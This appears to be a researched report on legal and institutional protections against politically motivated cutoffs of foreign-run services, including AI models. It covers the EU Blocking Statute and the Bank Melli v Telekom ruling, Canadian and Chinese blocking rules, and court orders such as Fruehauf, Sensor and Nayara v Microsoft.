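# Legal and institutional guarantees against politically motivated service cutoffs

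## How services get cut off and what a guarantee must do

Many states, firms and public institutions depend on services operated from abroad. Banks send payment instructions over foreign networks, ministries keep files in foreign data centres, armies communicate over foreign satellites, landlocked countries bring in fuel across a neighbour's territory, and offices use artificial intelligence (AI) models that run on servers in another country. These services can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a power fault, a bankruptcy or an unpaid bill. A cutoff, by contrast, is the withdrawal of a service from a user who wants to keep it and can pay for it. Governments, lawyers and companies have devised a range of guarantees against politically motivated cutoffs, including court orders, treaty clauses, immunities, contract promises, software deposited with a third party, systems that the user runs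 in its own country, and laws against obeying foreign sanctions.

The dependent is the user who relies on the service, and the provider is the company or organisation that runs it. The provider's home state is the state whose law governs its headquarters. A host state is one where an institution, a subsidiary or a data centre is located. A promise from one of these parties does not bind the others, so a provider can sincerely promise uninterrupted service and then receive an order from its home state that makes it a crime to keep the promise.

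### Four routes to a cutoff

The simplest way for a government to cut off a service is to order the provider to do it. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted the supply of chip-design software to customers in China, and Siemens restored full access only after the department lifted the restriction in July, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025). Siemens is a German group (Hawkins, *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal*), so the order can also come from a government outside the parent company's home country.

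A provider can also cut off a service on its own initiative. In 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president told staff that a review had found evidence supporting parts of a newspaper report on the mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited that use, so the customer had accepted this ground for a cutoff when it signed.

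The third route is over-compliance, in which a firm that fears penalties refuses business the sanctions do not forbid. Nobody orders the cutoff, and the provider itself may be willing to continue, since the refusal often starts with a bank or a supplier further up the chain. After 2018, the Swedish manufacturer Mölnlycke stopped sending bandages to Iranian patients with a severe skin disease because it could find no bank to handle the payments, although US sanctions exempted the bandages, according to *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes* (Douhan, 2022). A promise from Mölnlycke would have been of little use to those patients, because the banks that refused the payments had made no such promise.

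Finally, members of a shared institution can vote to cut off another member. In 2022 the governors of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a lender owned by its member states, suspended Russia's and Belarus's access to its resources over the invasion of Ukraine, as Porter reported in *Board of Governors vote for firm action against Russia and Belarus*. The bank's rules allowed this in exceptional circumstances, and SeeNews' *EBRD plans to cut off Russia, Belarus from its finance* reported that it required the votes of at least two-thirds of the governors.

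### Chokepoints and sanctions that reach abroad

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why few states can give orders with worldwide effect. It describes a "chokepoint effect", the capacity of privileged states to limit or penalise other parties' use of hubs, which are points in a network with far more connections than the rest. Users gather around hubs because a network becomes more useful as more people join it, and it is hard to leave alone. SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, had about 500 member firms in 1977 and some 11,000 by 2016. A state can close a chokepoint if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and its own laws and agencies allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman argued that because the United States lacked such laws for the internet, it could use the internet's hubs for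 surveillance but could not demand that another state be disconnected. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to the most advanced AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them.

A state that controls a hub can also discipline companies based elsewhere through extraterritorial sanctions, which it expects people and firms outside its territory to obey. Douhan, writing as the United Nations' independent expert on unilateral sanctions, describes two connections that the United States uses to penalise foreign deals with sanctioned parties. One is an intermediary on US soil, such as a correspondent bank, which handles payments for a foreign bank. The other is a system under US control, such as the clearing of dollar payments. A state can also threaten secondary sanctions, which shut a foreign firm out of the sanctioning state's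 markets or currency for dealing with the target. Penalties can be large. In 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas 9 billion dollars for processing transactions that involved countries under sanctions.

Fear of such penalties drives over-compliance. Douhan's broad 2022 definition covered "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions", whether a firm was worried about its legal exposure, its reputation or the cost of checking. The later definition in her Guiding Principles, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights* (2025), puts more weight on penalties for accidental violations. It is more useful for designing a guarantee, because a law can change a penalty more easily than it can change a reputation.

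European postal services made different choices under the same sanctions. In 2022 PostNord, the joint Swedish and Danish state postal company, suspended all Swedish mail to and from Russia and Belarus, citing European Union sanctions, while postal services elsewhere in the Union continued. Over-compliance can also persist after sanctions ease. Large international banks that had worked in Iran before the sanctions declined to return when the sanctions eased in 2016. Douhan suspects that governments sometimes write sanctions narrowly because they expect firms to go further than the text requires, which shifts some of the legal responsibility away from the governments. This also leaves people who depend on the services without an order to challenge in court.

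Douhan's evidence needs some care because she is a critic of unilateral sanctions, and the only governments that answered her call for submissions were those of Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. The Mölnlycke account reached her from an Iranian legal centre. But an EU official also described the practice, complaining after the 2022 sanctions that European banks were turning away deposits from Russians who lived in the Union and were not under sanctions.

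### What a guarantee can change

Some guarantees give whoever would cut off a service more to lose, some take away the power to cut it off, and some shorten the harm. They also differ in who has to keep a promise for them to work.

Most legal devices make a cutoff more costly. A non-discrimination clause is a promise to serve all eligible users on the same terms, and a continuity clause is a promise not to interrupt service, usually even during a dispute. Courts can back either with damages or fines. A guarantee must bind whoever decides on the cutoff, and that party must have something to lose where the dependent's courts or treaty partners can reach it. If the order comes from a home state, the guarantee must bind that state, normally by treaty. A blocking statute instead forbids firms to comply with listed foreign sanctions and penalizes those that do. It is also one of the few ways to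 bind a bank that has no contract with the dependent. In a shared institution, the founding treaty and its voting rules must bind the members.

Other guarantees remove the power to cut off service. With local hosting, the system runs on equipment controlled and operated by the dependent or a firm subject to its law. The dependent then doesn't need anyone abroad to keep a promise during a dispute, but the provider must have handed over a working copy beforehand. An open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, makes the handover easy. Immunities remove the legal power to cut off service rather than the technical power. In a headquarters agreement, a host state promises by treaty to protect an international institution and not interfere with it. The treaty binds only the host state, so the Dutch promises to the International Criminal Court could not stop the United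 States from sanctioning the court's officials. A provider's home state might also lack the power under its own law to order a cutoff. Farrell and Newman warn that such limits are slow to change but can give way when a government perceives a new external threat.

The remaining devices shorten the harm once a cutoff happens. Escrow is the deposit of code, keys, model weights or goods with a third party, who releases them on agreed conditions. Fuel reserves and a second supplier serve a similar purpose. The custodian must be bound to release the deposit and should be beyond the reach of the government that ordered the cutoff, or the same order will freeze the deposit. The wording of the release event, the condition that entitles the beneficiary to the deposit, matters just as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that existing continuity plans covered a provider's failure but not cases where the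 law requires a healthy provider to withdraw. A release event that covers only bankruptcy would leave the same gap.

### A simple model

The dependent's side fits in one line:

expected yearly loss = p × d × T

A firm's expected yearly loss from cutoffs is p × d × T, where p is the yearly chance of a cutoff, d is the loss per day, and T is the number of days until a substitute works. For an illustrative firm with p = 5%, d = 2 million euros and T = 180 days, the expected loss is 18 million euros a year. A treaty or contract that halves p reduces this to 9 million. A standby system that cuts T to 20 days reduces it to 2 million, so the firm could spend up to 16 million a year on the standby without losing money.

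A given percentage cut in p or in T saves the same amount. But the dependent party can often cut T alone and test the result at a convenient time, whereas p depends on the changing attitude of a foreign government. States with enough money have taken this approach. Because the United States could deny its GPS satellite signal in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own navigation systems, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars.

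The average doesn't show that the illustrative firm loses 360 million euros in the year of the cutoff, which may put it out of business, or that d is rarely the same every day. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) relays a Reuters report that Elon Musk ordered his satellite internet service cut over areas of Ukraine in the middle of an offensive, and that surveillance drones went dark. For an army in that position, most of the damage falls in the first hours, so a substitute that works after 20 days is hardly better than one that works after 180.

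The party doing the cutting has a sum of its own. It acts if

gain > lost revenue + retaliation + (penalty × chance that the penalty is enforced)

Suppose a cutoff is worth 50 million euros to the party imposing it, which expects to lose 15 million in revenue and 20 million through retaliation. A 100 million penalty with a 10% chance of enforcement adds 10 million in expected costs, for a total of 45 million, so the cutoff still goes ahead. A 20% chance of enforcement raises the total to 55 million, which is enough to deter it. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect on paper, but if nobody expects it to be collected, a larger penalty adds almost nothing to the expected cost.

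This calculation works best when the same party gains from a cutoff and bears its cost. When a home state orders the cutoff, the government gains and the company bears much of the cost. The Edge Singapore reported that China supplied about 16% of revenue at Synopsys and 12% at Cadence, two American makers of chip-design software that the 2025 restrictions also hit, and those sales did not stop the order. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same point about AI. Developers earn a growing share of their income from users outside the United States, which makes withdrawal unattractive to them, but a government can direct them to withdraw anyway. The company must then choose between the penalty for disobeying its government and the penalty for failing its customer. A guarantee that binds only the provider has to make the second penalty larger than the first, and the BNP Paribas fine gives an idea of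 how large the first can be.

The two sums are also connected. When a cutoff is meant to force the dependent to do something, the cutter's gain depends on how much the cutoff hurts and for how long. A working substitute therefore lowers p as well as T, so the figure of 2 million euros is probably somewhat too high.

### When a guarantee has held

A guarantee has held if service continued or returned because of it, and not because the politics changed. The return of service after the 2025 US restrictions on chip design software does not meet this test. Synopsys (2025) received notice of its restriction in a letter dated 29 May and of the reversal in another dated 2 July, about five weeks later. *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025), a Reuters report in the Oman Observer, links the reversal to a thaw between the two governments and to Chinese concessions on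 rare earths, whose export Beijing had limited. Washington and Beijing made their trade deal after the cutoff, partly to end it, so it was not a guarantee already in place.

In October 2019 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced that it would bar users in Venezuela because of a US executive order. Engadget (2019) reported some debate over whether Adobe had read too much into an order aimed at the Venezuelan government, not ordinary citizens. Within weeks Adobe had a US licence to serve the whole country and told customers who had lost access that it would restore their services within a week. The licence brought service back, but it was a permission from the same government that had issued the order, and the customers had no right to it.

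The test underrates guarantees that work by deterrence. If the threat of a treaty penalty keeps a government from ever ordering a cutoff, there is no episode to examine, and the guarantee gets no credit. Counting years without a cutoff would be worse, because a dependent with p = 5% can expect 19 such years in every 20 even without a guarantee. Cases in which somebody ordered or attempted a cutoff and the service kept running are better evidence.

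## Laws that forbid firms to obey a foreign cutoff order

The best-tested blocking statute is the European Union's, adopted in November 1996 to counter the effect on European business of laws like the US Helms-Burton Act. That act, passed earlier the same year, extended the US embargo against Cuba to companies outside the United States.

### What the regulation requires

*Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (Council of the European Union, 2018) forbids firms to obey only those foreign laws that are listed in its annex. The annex lists six American acts and two sets of American regulations, all concerned with Cuba or Iran. Schmidt (2026), in *Hintergrund, aktuelle Rechtsprechung und aktuelle rechtspolitische Entwicklungen im Bereich der Sanktionsabwehr*, a German study of the Union's defences against sanctions, adds that the annex refers to each law as it stood on the day of listing. The regulation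 therefore does not cover a later American amendment until the law's entry is updated.

Under Article 11, the regulation binds companies incorporated in the Union, EU nationals resident there, most other residents, and individuals who work on its territory. It therefore covers an American company's Irish or German subsidiary but not the American company itself. If the US government orders a software company in California to stop serving a customer, and the company does so from California, the regulation does not forbid it.

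Under Article 2, anyone whose economic interests are affected by a listed law must inform the European Commission within 30 days. In a company, directors and managers have this duty. Article 3 keeps the information confidential. The Commission is supposed to learn from the reports how much damage the foreign laws do, but a firm that has already complied with the sanctions would be reporting its own offence.

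Under Article 4, foreign judgments and administrative decisions that apply a listed law have no effect in the Union. A claimant who wins damages in Florida over confiscated Cuban property cannot collect them in Madrid. The article protects only a company's assets in the Union, so an American court can still enforce the judgment against its assets in the United States.

The central rule, Article 5, bars anyone covered by the regulation from complying with a requirement or prohibition based on a listed law, whether "actively or by deliberate omission", including through a subsidiary. On request, the Commission can authorise a firm to comply if refusing would seriously damage the firm's interests or the Union's. A committee of member-state representatives assists with the decision.

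Article 6 entitles firms to recover their losses, including legal costs, from whoever caused them. A court may order the seizure and sale of that party's assets in the Union, including shares in European companies. But Schmidt reports that claimants have trouble working out whom to sue and where that party keeps its assets. When a US government measure causes the loss, the obvious defendant is a foreign state, which can usually plead immunity.

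Article 9 leaves penalties to the member states and requires them to be "effective, proportional and dissuasive".

### How a law gets onto the list

Since 2014 the Commission has been able to change the annex by a delegated act, which it adopts alone under power delegated by the legislature. To be added, a foreign law must apply extraterritorially and harm the interests of the Union and of people or companies with rights under its treaties. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have two months to object, and either can extend this period by four months. The act takes effect if neither objects, or earlier if both confirm that they won't. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

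The Commission has used the procedure to add the laws behind the US sanctions on Iran to the annex. On 8 May 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which it had lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The Commission adopted its delegated act on 6 June, and the new annex applied from 7 August, 91 days after the announcement. That was quick enough because the United States phased its sanctions in, and the ones that mattered most to Iranian banks did not return until 5 November. A new entry would come too late to help against a cutoff that took effect overnight.

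The listing power also has a gap, because it covers laws that govern the conduct of firms abroad, while much of the power to cut off technology comes from ordinary export controls on what leaves the home state. The 2025 US restrictions on chip-design software applied to Siemens, a company incorporated in the Union, but the annex did not list them.

### What the firm stands to lose

In Germany a breach of Article 5 carries a fine of up to 500,000 euros, while the United States fined BNP Paribas 9 billion dollars, more than 10,000 times as much. The comparison slightly overstates the American penalty, because a firm caught by secondary sanctions would more often lose access than pay a fine. The annex lists the likely damage, such as refusal of loans from American banks and limits on the accounts through which foreign banks clear dollars.

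Losing access to the US market can be a larger threat to a company than the fine. The maximum German fine is 500,000 euros. If a European company makes a profit of 1 billion euros a year in the United States and sees even a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing one year's profit there, its expected loss is 1 million euros, so paying the fine is cheaper. In practice the fine deters even less, because no authority had yet fined a company under the regulation, according to Schmidt. She cites the legal scholar Gernert, who argues that authorities have little reason to punish their own firms when the economic consequences for those firms could be considerable.

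Member states could raise the fine, but the regulation requires proportional penalties, so a court would have to consider the losses the firm faced abroad. The remaining option is private lawsuits. Under German law, a termination that breaks a statutory ban is void, so the provider still owes the service and can't get rid of the customer by paying a fine. The main test of this approach concerned a telephone contract in Hamburg.

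### Bank Melli against Telekom

Bank Melli Iran, owned by the Iranian state, bought telephone and internet lines for its German branch from Telekom Deutschland. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021) records that the bank always paid on time and that the branch could not do business without the lines. On 5 November 2018 the United States restored sanctions that threatened anyone who traded with the bank. Eleven days later Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect, and it did the same to at least four other companies in Germany with links to Iran.

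Telekom's likely motive was to protect its business in the United States, where its parent group, Deutsche Telekom, made about half of its turnover. Lieberknecht, then a researcher at Harvard Law School, points out that the group was also seeking approval for a multi-billion-dollar merger of its American subsidiary, while the contract in Hamburg was commercially insignificant. The US ambassador to Germany thanked the company on Twitter.

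The bank went to court, and on 28 November 2018, twelve days after the cancellation, a regional court in Hamburg ordered Telekom to keep performing the contracts until the normal notice periods ended, the last in January 2021. In December Telekom gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, and the regional court accepted that notice as lawful. On appeal, Hamburg's higher regional court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg how to interpret Article 5.

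German courts had disagreed about whether the ban applied, and one in Cologne had ruled that it applied only if an American authority had ordered the company to act. The Court of Justice rejected this in December 2021. It reasoned that sanctions work largely through the threat of punishment, so a ban that required an individual order would miss most of their effect. Under this reading, the ban covers some over-compliance, because a firm that acts out of fear, without any order, can still break the law.

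The firm's motive is harder to prove. The Court held that a firm may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. The German rule put the whole burden of proof on the customer. The judges saw that this could make the ban unenforceable, because the firm holds the evidence of its motive and that evidence may count as a business secret. They therefore required the firm to prove that it was not complying with a listed law if all the evidence before the court suggests at first sight that it was. A cancellation eleven days after the sanctions returned, together with four similar ones, is the sort of evidence that could shift the burden.

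The Court added that annulling the termination must not have disproportionate effects on the firm, because it limits the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The national court has to weigh the regulation's aims against the likelihood and size of the firm's losses. It should also consider whether the firm asked the Commission for authorisation. Telekom apparently had not, which counted against it. De Waard (2022), in *EU court addresses Blocking Statute's Catch-22, but important questions remain*, noted that a firm which escapes annulment may still face a fine.

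Hogan (2021), who advised the judges in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH*, supplied part of their reasoning on orders and evidence. But he wrote, in a passage that Lieberknecht quotes, that "it gives me no particular pleasure to arrive at this particular result".

### What the German courts did with the ruling

Hamburg's higher regional court decided the case on 14 October 2022. According to Schmidt, it judged Telekom's motive by what the company believed, regardless of whether the American law actually covered the contract. Schmidt objects that this punishes a state of mind even where no sanction applied, and makes the European ban wider than the law it is meant to block. Her objection implies that the court found a breach. Tehran Bureau's *Court reaffirms EU Blocking Statute* also presents the outcome as a victory for the statute, though it dates the ruling a year later. The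 court allowed no further appeal.

The principle took almost four years to settle. A bank branch could not have lasted that long without telephones, so the early order of November 2018 did more to keep the service running than the final judgment could. That order lasted only until the notice periods ended, so any customer with a long notice period in its contract has some of the same protection without a blocking statute, provided a court will enforce it quickly.

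Another dispute concerned whether a firm must defy foreign sanctions while it waits for authorisation to comply. Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for investors, froze the accounts of a customer affected by the Iran sanctions and applied to the Commission for permission. Under the Commission's guidance, applying did not suspend the ban on complying, so the firm was still required to defy the sanctions until it got an answer, and the rules set no firm deadline for one. In 2023 a Frankfurt appeal court found it disproportionate to enforce the ban in the meantime, unless the Union's interest clearly outweighed the firm's threatened losses. In March 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that approach and told judges to weigh the interests themselves. It also accepted that a firm may have a defence against damages if defying the foreign sanctions would have been unreasonable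 for it. Schmidt sees this defence as another way for firms that comply with foreign sanctions to avoid liability.

Authorisations can also leave the customer with little to argue, because the fourteen criteria are almost entirely about the firm and the Union. They include a foreign investigation of the firm, the risk of bankruptcy, and consequences for financial stability. The German judges who referred the Telekom case observed that the regulation does not directly aim to protect the sanctioned customer, even though that customer usually brings the lawsuit.

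Individuals have done better. Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance* describes a German national of Iranian descent who had been with his bank for more than thirty years. The bank closed his accounts in November 2020, soon after the US Treasury put him on its blacklist. In June 2025 the Frankfurt appeal court awarded him compensation, relying on how soon the closure followed the blacklisting. The statute had not prevented the cutoff, however, and he went without the accounts for years.

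### A Dutch software supplier

The clearest case of a court using the Blocking Statute to keep a service running came from The Hague. The American investment firm KKR was taking over Exact, a Dutch maker of business software, which exposed Exact to the US embargo on Cuba. Exact then tried to end its contract with PAM International, a Curaçao company with customers in Cuba. In June 2019, in summary proceedings, the district court ordered Exact to keep performing the contract because the statute did not allow it to stop on account of the embargo.

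This dispute is closer to many ordinary software contracts than the Telekom case is. PAM had chosen a European provider, and the risk of an American cutoff arose later, when the provider changed owners. A customer can check a provider's home state when it signs and still find, a few years later, that the parent company is subject to a different government. The statute helped here because Exact remained a Dutch company operating in the Netherlands, where the court could enforce its order.

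### SWIFT and INSTEX

In November 2018 the same statute failed to protect a much more important service, SWIFT's financial messaging. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so Article 11 covers it. Since August, the annex had listed the American law that threatens anyone who provides "specialized financial messaging services" to Iran's central bank and other blacklisted Iranian institutions. A few days before the American sanctions returned, the US Treasury secretary warned that SWIFT could face sanctions. On 5 November SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks' access. It called the step regrettable and said it was acting in the interest of the stability and integrity of the global financial system. It did not mention American law.

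SWIFT received no penalty for suspending Iranian banks. The law was weak here less because of its wording than because of what SWIFT and its members could lose. Sanctions on SWIFT could have disrupted payments for thousands of banks that had nothing to do with Iran. If an Iranian bank had sued under the 2021 test, SWIFT could have argued that annulling the suspension would do disproportionate harm. It could also have asked for authorisation, since the Commission's criteria include key Union infrastructure and spillover into other sectors. The exceptions therefore fit a hub like SWIFT better than almost any other firm.

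SWIFT's decision also weakened customers' protection against losing smaller services. Bank Melli was among the banks that lost access to SWIFT, and Schmidt attributes Telekom's cancellation partly to an expectation that the bank would now become insolvent. The referring court in Hamburg thought that a firm may end a contract for purely economic reasons unconnected with sanctions. Once a hub like SWIFT has cut a customer off, every other supplier has something like an economic reason to end its own contract, and a judge has to decide how far the customer's poor credit is separate from the sanctions that caused it.

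To get around the problem, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX in Paris in January 2019. The company would let European firms trade with Iran without cross-border payments, dollars or American banks. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter to Iran, and a matching institution in Tehran would settle payments between the Iranian importer and exporter. INSTEX began with food and medical goods, which the United States already exempted, so it was aimed at the obstacle that had stopped Mölnlycke's bandages.

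INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European states, closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Its method of offsetting payments also needed trade in both directions. European companies had largely stopped buying Iranian oil for fear of American sanctions, so few euros were available to pay the exporters. Although INSTEX could replace a bank, companies with American business were still unwilling to trade.

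### Canada's pyjamas and China's refineries

Canada's blocking law, the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, dates from the 1980s, and the government strengthened it in response to the US Helms-Burton Act. An order under the law forbids Canadian companies to follow the US embargo on Cuba, with fines of up to 1.5 million Canadian dollars. The best-known test came in March 1997, when Walmart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shelves after learning where they came from. The Canadian government opened an investigation but did not prosecute. The pyjamas were back on sale within about two weeks, although selling them exposed the subsidiary's American parent to legal trouble in the United States.

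The Walmart episode is relevant to anyone who relies on an American company. Canada could not forbid the parent to obey US law, but it could bind the subsidiary, which had staff, shops and customers in Canada and could sell the goods without the parent's help. A subsidiary that only resells access to a system run from the United States is much less able to continue the service if the parent cuts off access.

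China adopted blocking rules in January 2021 but did not use them for more than five years. On 24 April 2026 the US Treasury blacklisted the refinery company Hengli over alleged trade in Iranian oil, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026). On 2 May the Chinese commerce ministry issued its first order under the rules. The order covers Hengli and four other Chinese companies and, according to the Chinese law firm Fangda, provides that the American measures "shall not be recognized, enforced, or complied with". Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreign nationals in China.

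The Chinese order names the companies it protects, whereas the European annex names laws. Naming companies makes an order easier to issue quickly, and the ministry issued this one eight days after the Hengli listing. It also leaves more to the government's choice, since a sanctioned company has no protection under the order until the ministry names it. Most of the firms caught between the American and Chinese governments are banks. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* reports that the Treasury had warned American and foreign financial institutions that they could face sanctions for handling the refineries' transactions. A foreign bank with a subsidiary in Shanghai now has to consider both governments.

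China can threaten such a bank with more than a fine. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lists visa bans and asset freezes under a 2021 law, and exit bans, limits on data transfers and seizure of intellectual property under 2025 regulations. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* adds that Chinese parties harmed by a firm's compliance can sue it for damages and demand that it stop. For a company with large Chinese sales, these penalties could come much closer to the American ones than a 500,000 euro fine does. It is harder to establish whether they kept any payment service open for the refineries, because banks seldom announce which customers they have dropped.

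Such laws may also affect European firms. A separate Chinese decree, in force since 7 April 2026, lets the government identify foreign measures as unlawful and prohibit compliance with them. On 15 May the Chinese justice ministry used it against the European Commission's investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese company, under the Union's rules on foreign subsidies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*. The Union regards that investigation as ordinary enforcement inside its own market.

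### Why size matters, and the argument over reform

The European statute has worked best where the firm had little to lose by obeying it. Exact had one reseller's contract at stake and the Frankfurt bank had one man's accounts, while SWIFT faced a threat to its whole business. The proportionality test strengthens this pattern, because a court must give more weight to a firm's losses the larger and more probable they are, so a more credible foreign threat gives the firm a better case for giving in. Telekom is a partial exception, since it had enormous American interests and still seems to have lost, probably in part because it never asked for authorisation and could not easily show that Washington would punish it over a telephone line.

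The statute also does not require any firm, whatever its size, to take on a sanctioned customer. A provider that declines a new customer or lets a fixed-term contract expire is much harder to challenge than one that cancels a contract partway through.

The statute may have achieved more in negotiations than in court. After the European Union adopted it and brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization, the United States agreed in the late 1990s not to apply the disputed parts of Helms-Burton to Europeans. Lieberknecht credits a diplomatic compromise, and it is hard to separate the statute's contribution from that of the trade complaint. The concession depended on successive presidents upholding it, and in 2019 the Trump administration let lawsuits over confiscated Cuban property go ahead.

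The Commission opened a review in 2021 to deter extraterritorial sanctions more effectively and to reduce European firms' compliance costs. These aims conflict, because the most direct way to strengthen the ban is to make breaking it more expensive for European firms. Respondents to the public consultation agreed that the Union needs a blocking statute, but businesses complained that this one traps the companies it is meant to protect. SPECTARIS, a German association of optical and medical technology firms, found the conditions for authorisation too strict and serious damage too hard to prove. Schmidt proposes a faster authorisation procedure, more uniform enforcement and better compensation for firms that obey the ban. Faster authorisation would help firms that want to comply with foreign sanctions, but it would not help a customer about to lose a service.

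Compensation could change the firm's calculation, provided the money came from public funds and did not depend on a successful lawsuit against an American defendant. The sums would be very large for a company like Deutsche Telekom. Schmidt also wants the statute to work with the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since the end of 2023, which allows the EU to answer economic pressure with trade restrictions. Unlike a fine on a European company, such restrictions would put some of the cost on the government that orders the cutoff.

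However strong the statute's provisions become, a dependent cannot count on them if the Union does not want to defend it. The Commission last changed the annex in 2018. Schmidt calls the statute highly political and selective because the annex leaves out the American sanctions on Russia, which the Union broadly supports. The Commission faces the same choice over the US sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which campaigners want it to list.

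## Court orders that made suppliers deliver

A dependent without the protection of a blocking statute may still be able to enforce its contract in a local court. A French court in 1965 and a Dutch court in 1982 made suppliers carry out contracts against the wishes of the US government, well before the European Union had a blocking statute. Since 2025 an Indian oil refinery has tried the same approach with software.

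### What a court can do

A multinational group usually sells abroad through subsidiaries, each a company under the law of the place where it is incorporated. A French court therefore has jurisdiction over a French subsidiary even if all its shareholders live in Detroit. If the subsidiary signed the contract, the customer can sue it in the local courts, whether or not the parent takes part.

A full trial can take years, so the customer normally asks for an interim order, which lasts until the trial. The judge asks whether the customer has a good case at first sight and which side would suffer more if the interim decision turned out to be wrong, but leaves the question of who is right to the trial. Courts are usually more cautious about ordering a firm to resume a service than about ordering it to leave things as they are.

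A daily penalty gives the firm a reason to obey the court. Suppose a subsidiary expects to lose 20 million euros if it defies its parent's government, and a local court charges it 100,000 euros for each day that it fails to deliver. After 200 days the penalties equal that loss, so a firm that expects the court to keep charging it for longer would do better to deliver at the start.

If a supplier's managers still follow their parent company's instructions not to deliver, a court may be able to put an administrator in charge of the supplier. Unlike a penalty, this takes the decision whether to deliver away from the managers.

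### Trailers for China

In 1965, French courts used an administrator to make a supplier deliver. Berliet, a French company, had ordered a large volume of trailers, semi-trailers and other truck equipment for export to the People's Republic of China, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. The seller, Fruehauf-France, was also based in France, but shareholders affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held a majority of its shares. American authorities began to investigate the deal, and the US Treasury opposed the delivery.

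The American shareholders could normally have used their majority to stop the sale, but the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of an administrator to carry out the contract, so they could no longer block it by voting. Berliet then needed nothing from them, because it was a French company buying from another French company and was itself responsible for sending the trailers on to China.

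Appointing an administrator can also help the parent company defend itself in its own country. A government can hold a parent responsible for a subsidiary's sales because the parent controls the subsidiary. Once a foreign court has given that control to someone else, the parent can argue that it could not stop the delivery. It cannot argue this if the court only imposes a daily penalty, because it could still tell the subsidiary to pay the penalty and refuse to deliver.

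### Geophones for the Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the United States extended its embargo on equipment for the Soviet Union's Siberian gas pipeline to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. One of them was Sensor Nederland, incorporated and domiciled in the Netherlands. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, it had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, and spare parts to a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles. The delivery terms named the Soviet Union as the destination.

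When Sensor refused to deliver, the buyer sued in The Hague. On 17 September 1982 the district court ordered Sensor to perform the contract and set a daily penalty for non-compliance. Its judgment, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), dealt with whether the US president could enforce an embargo against companies outside the United States. International law generally prohibits a state from regulating conduct abroad, so the court considered the recognised exceptions.

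Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are, but Sensor was a Dutch company despite its American shareholders. The protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security, and the court did not accept that it covered an embargo serving foreign policy. The effects doctrine applies to conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects inside the regulating state, and a sale from the Netherlands to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union had no such effects.

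The reasoning depends heavily on where the supplier was incorporated. Had the buyer ordered the geophones from an American company, the nationality principle would have supported the embargo, and a Dutch judge would have had much less reason to disregard it. The same limit applies to any customer that contracts directly with the foreign parent.

### Nayara and Microsoft

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns about 49% of Nayara. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. India had not sanctioned Nayara. Nayara complained that it could not access its own data and tools despite fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

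Nayara Energy asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft continue its services under their business agreement while the dispute went on. Microsoft's Indian subsidiary was not represented at the first hearing, on 28 July. The judge did not order it to do anything (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). He had the subsidiary notified and set the next hearing for 30 July.

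By then the services were back. Nayara's lawyers told the judge this at the start of the hearing and agreed that he might not need to make an urgent order, but they wanted the main case to continue. He closed the case, leaving Nayara free to file again and all the parties' rights and arguments open. A week later he amended the order so that Nayara could send Microsoft any remaining grievances, which Microsoft would address.

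The orders contain no ruling in Nayara's favour, although the company described the outcome that way and WorldECR described it similarly in the headline of *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). The lawsuit may well have led Microsoft to act sooner, since it restored the services within two days of the first hearing and just before the second. But this does not show whether an Indian court could have forced Microsoft to restore them.

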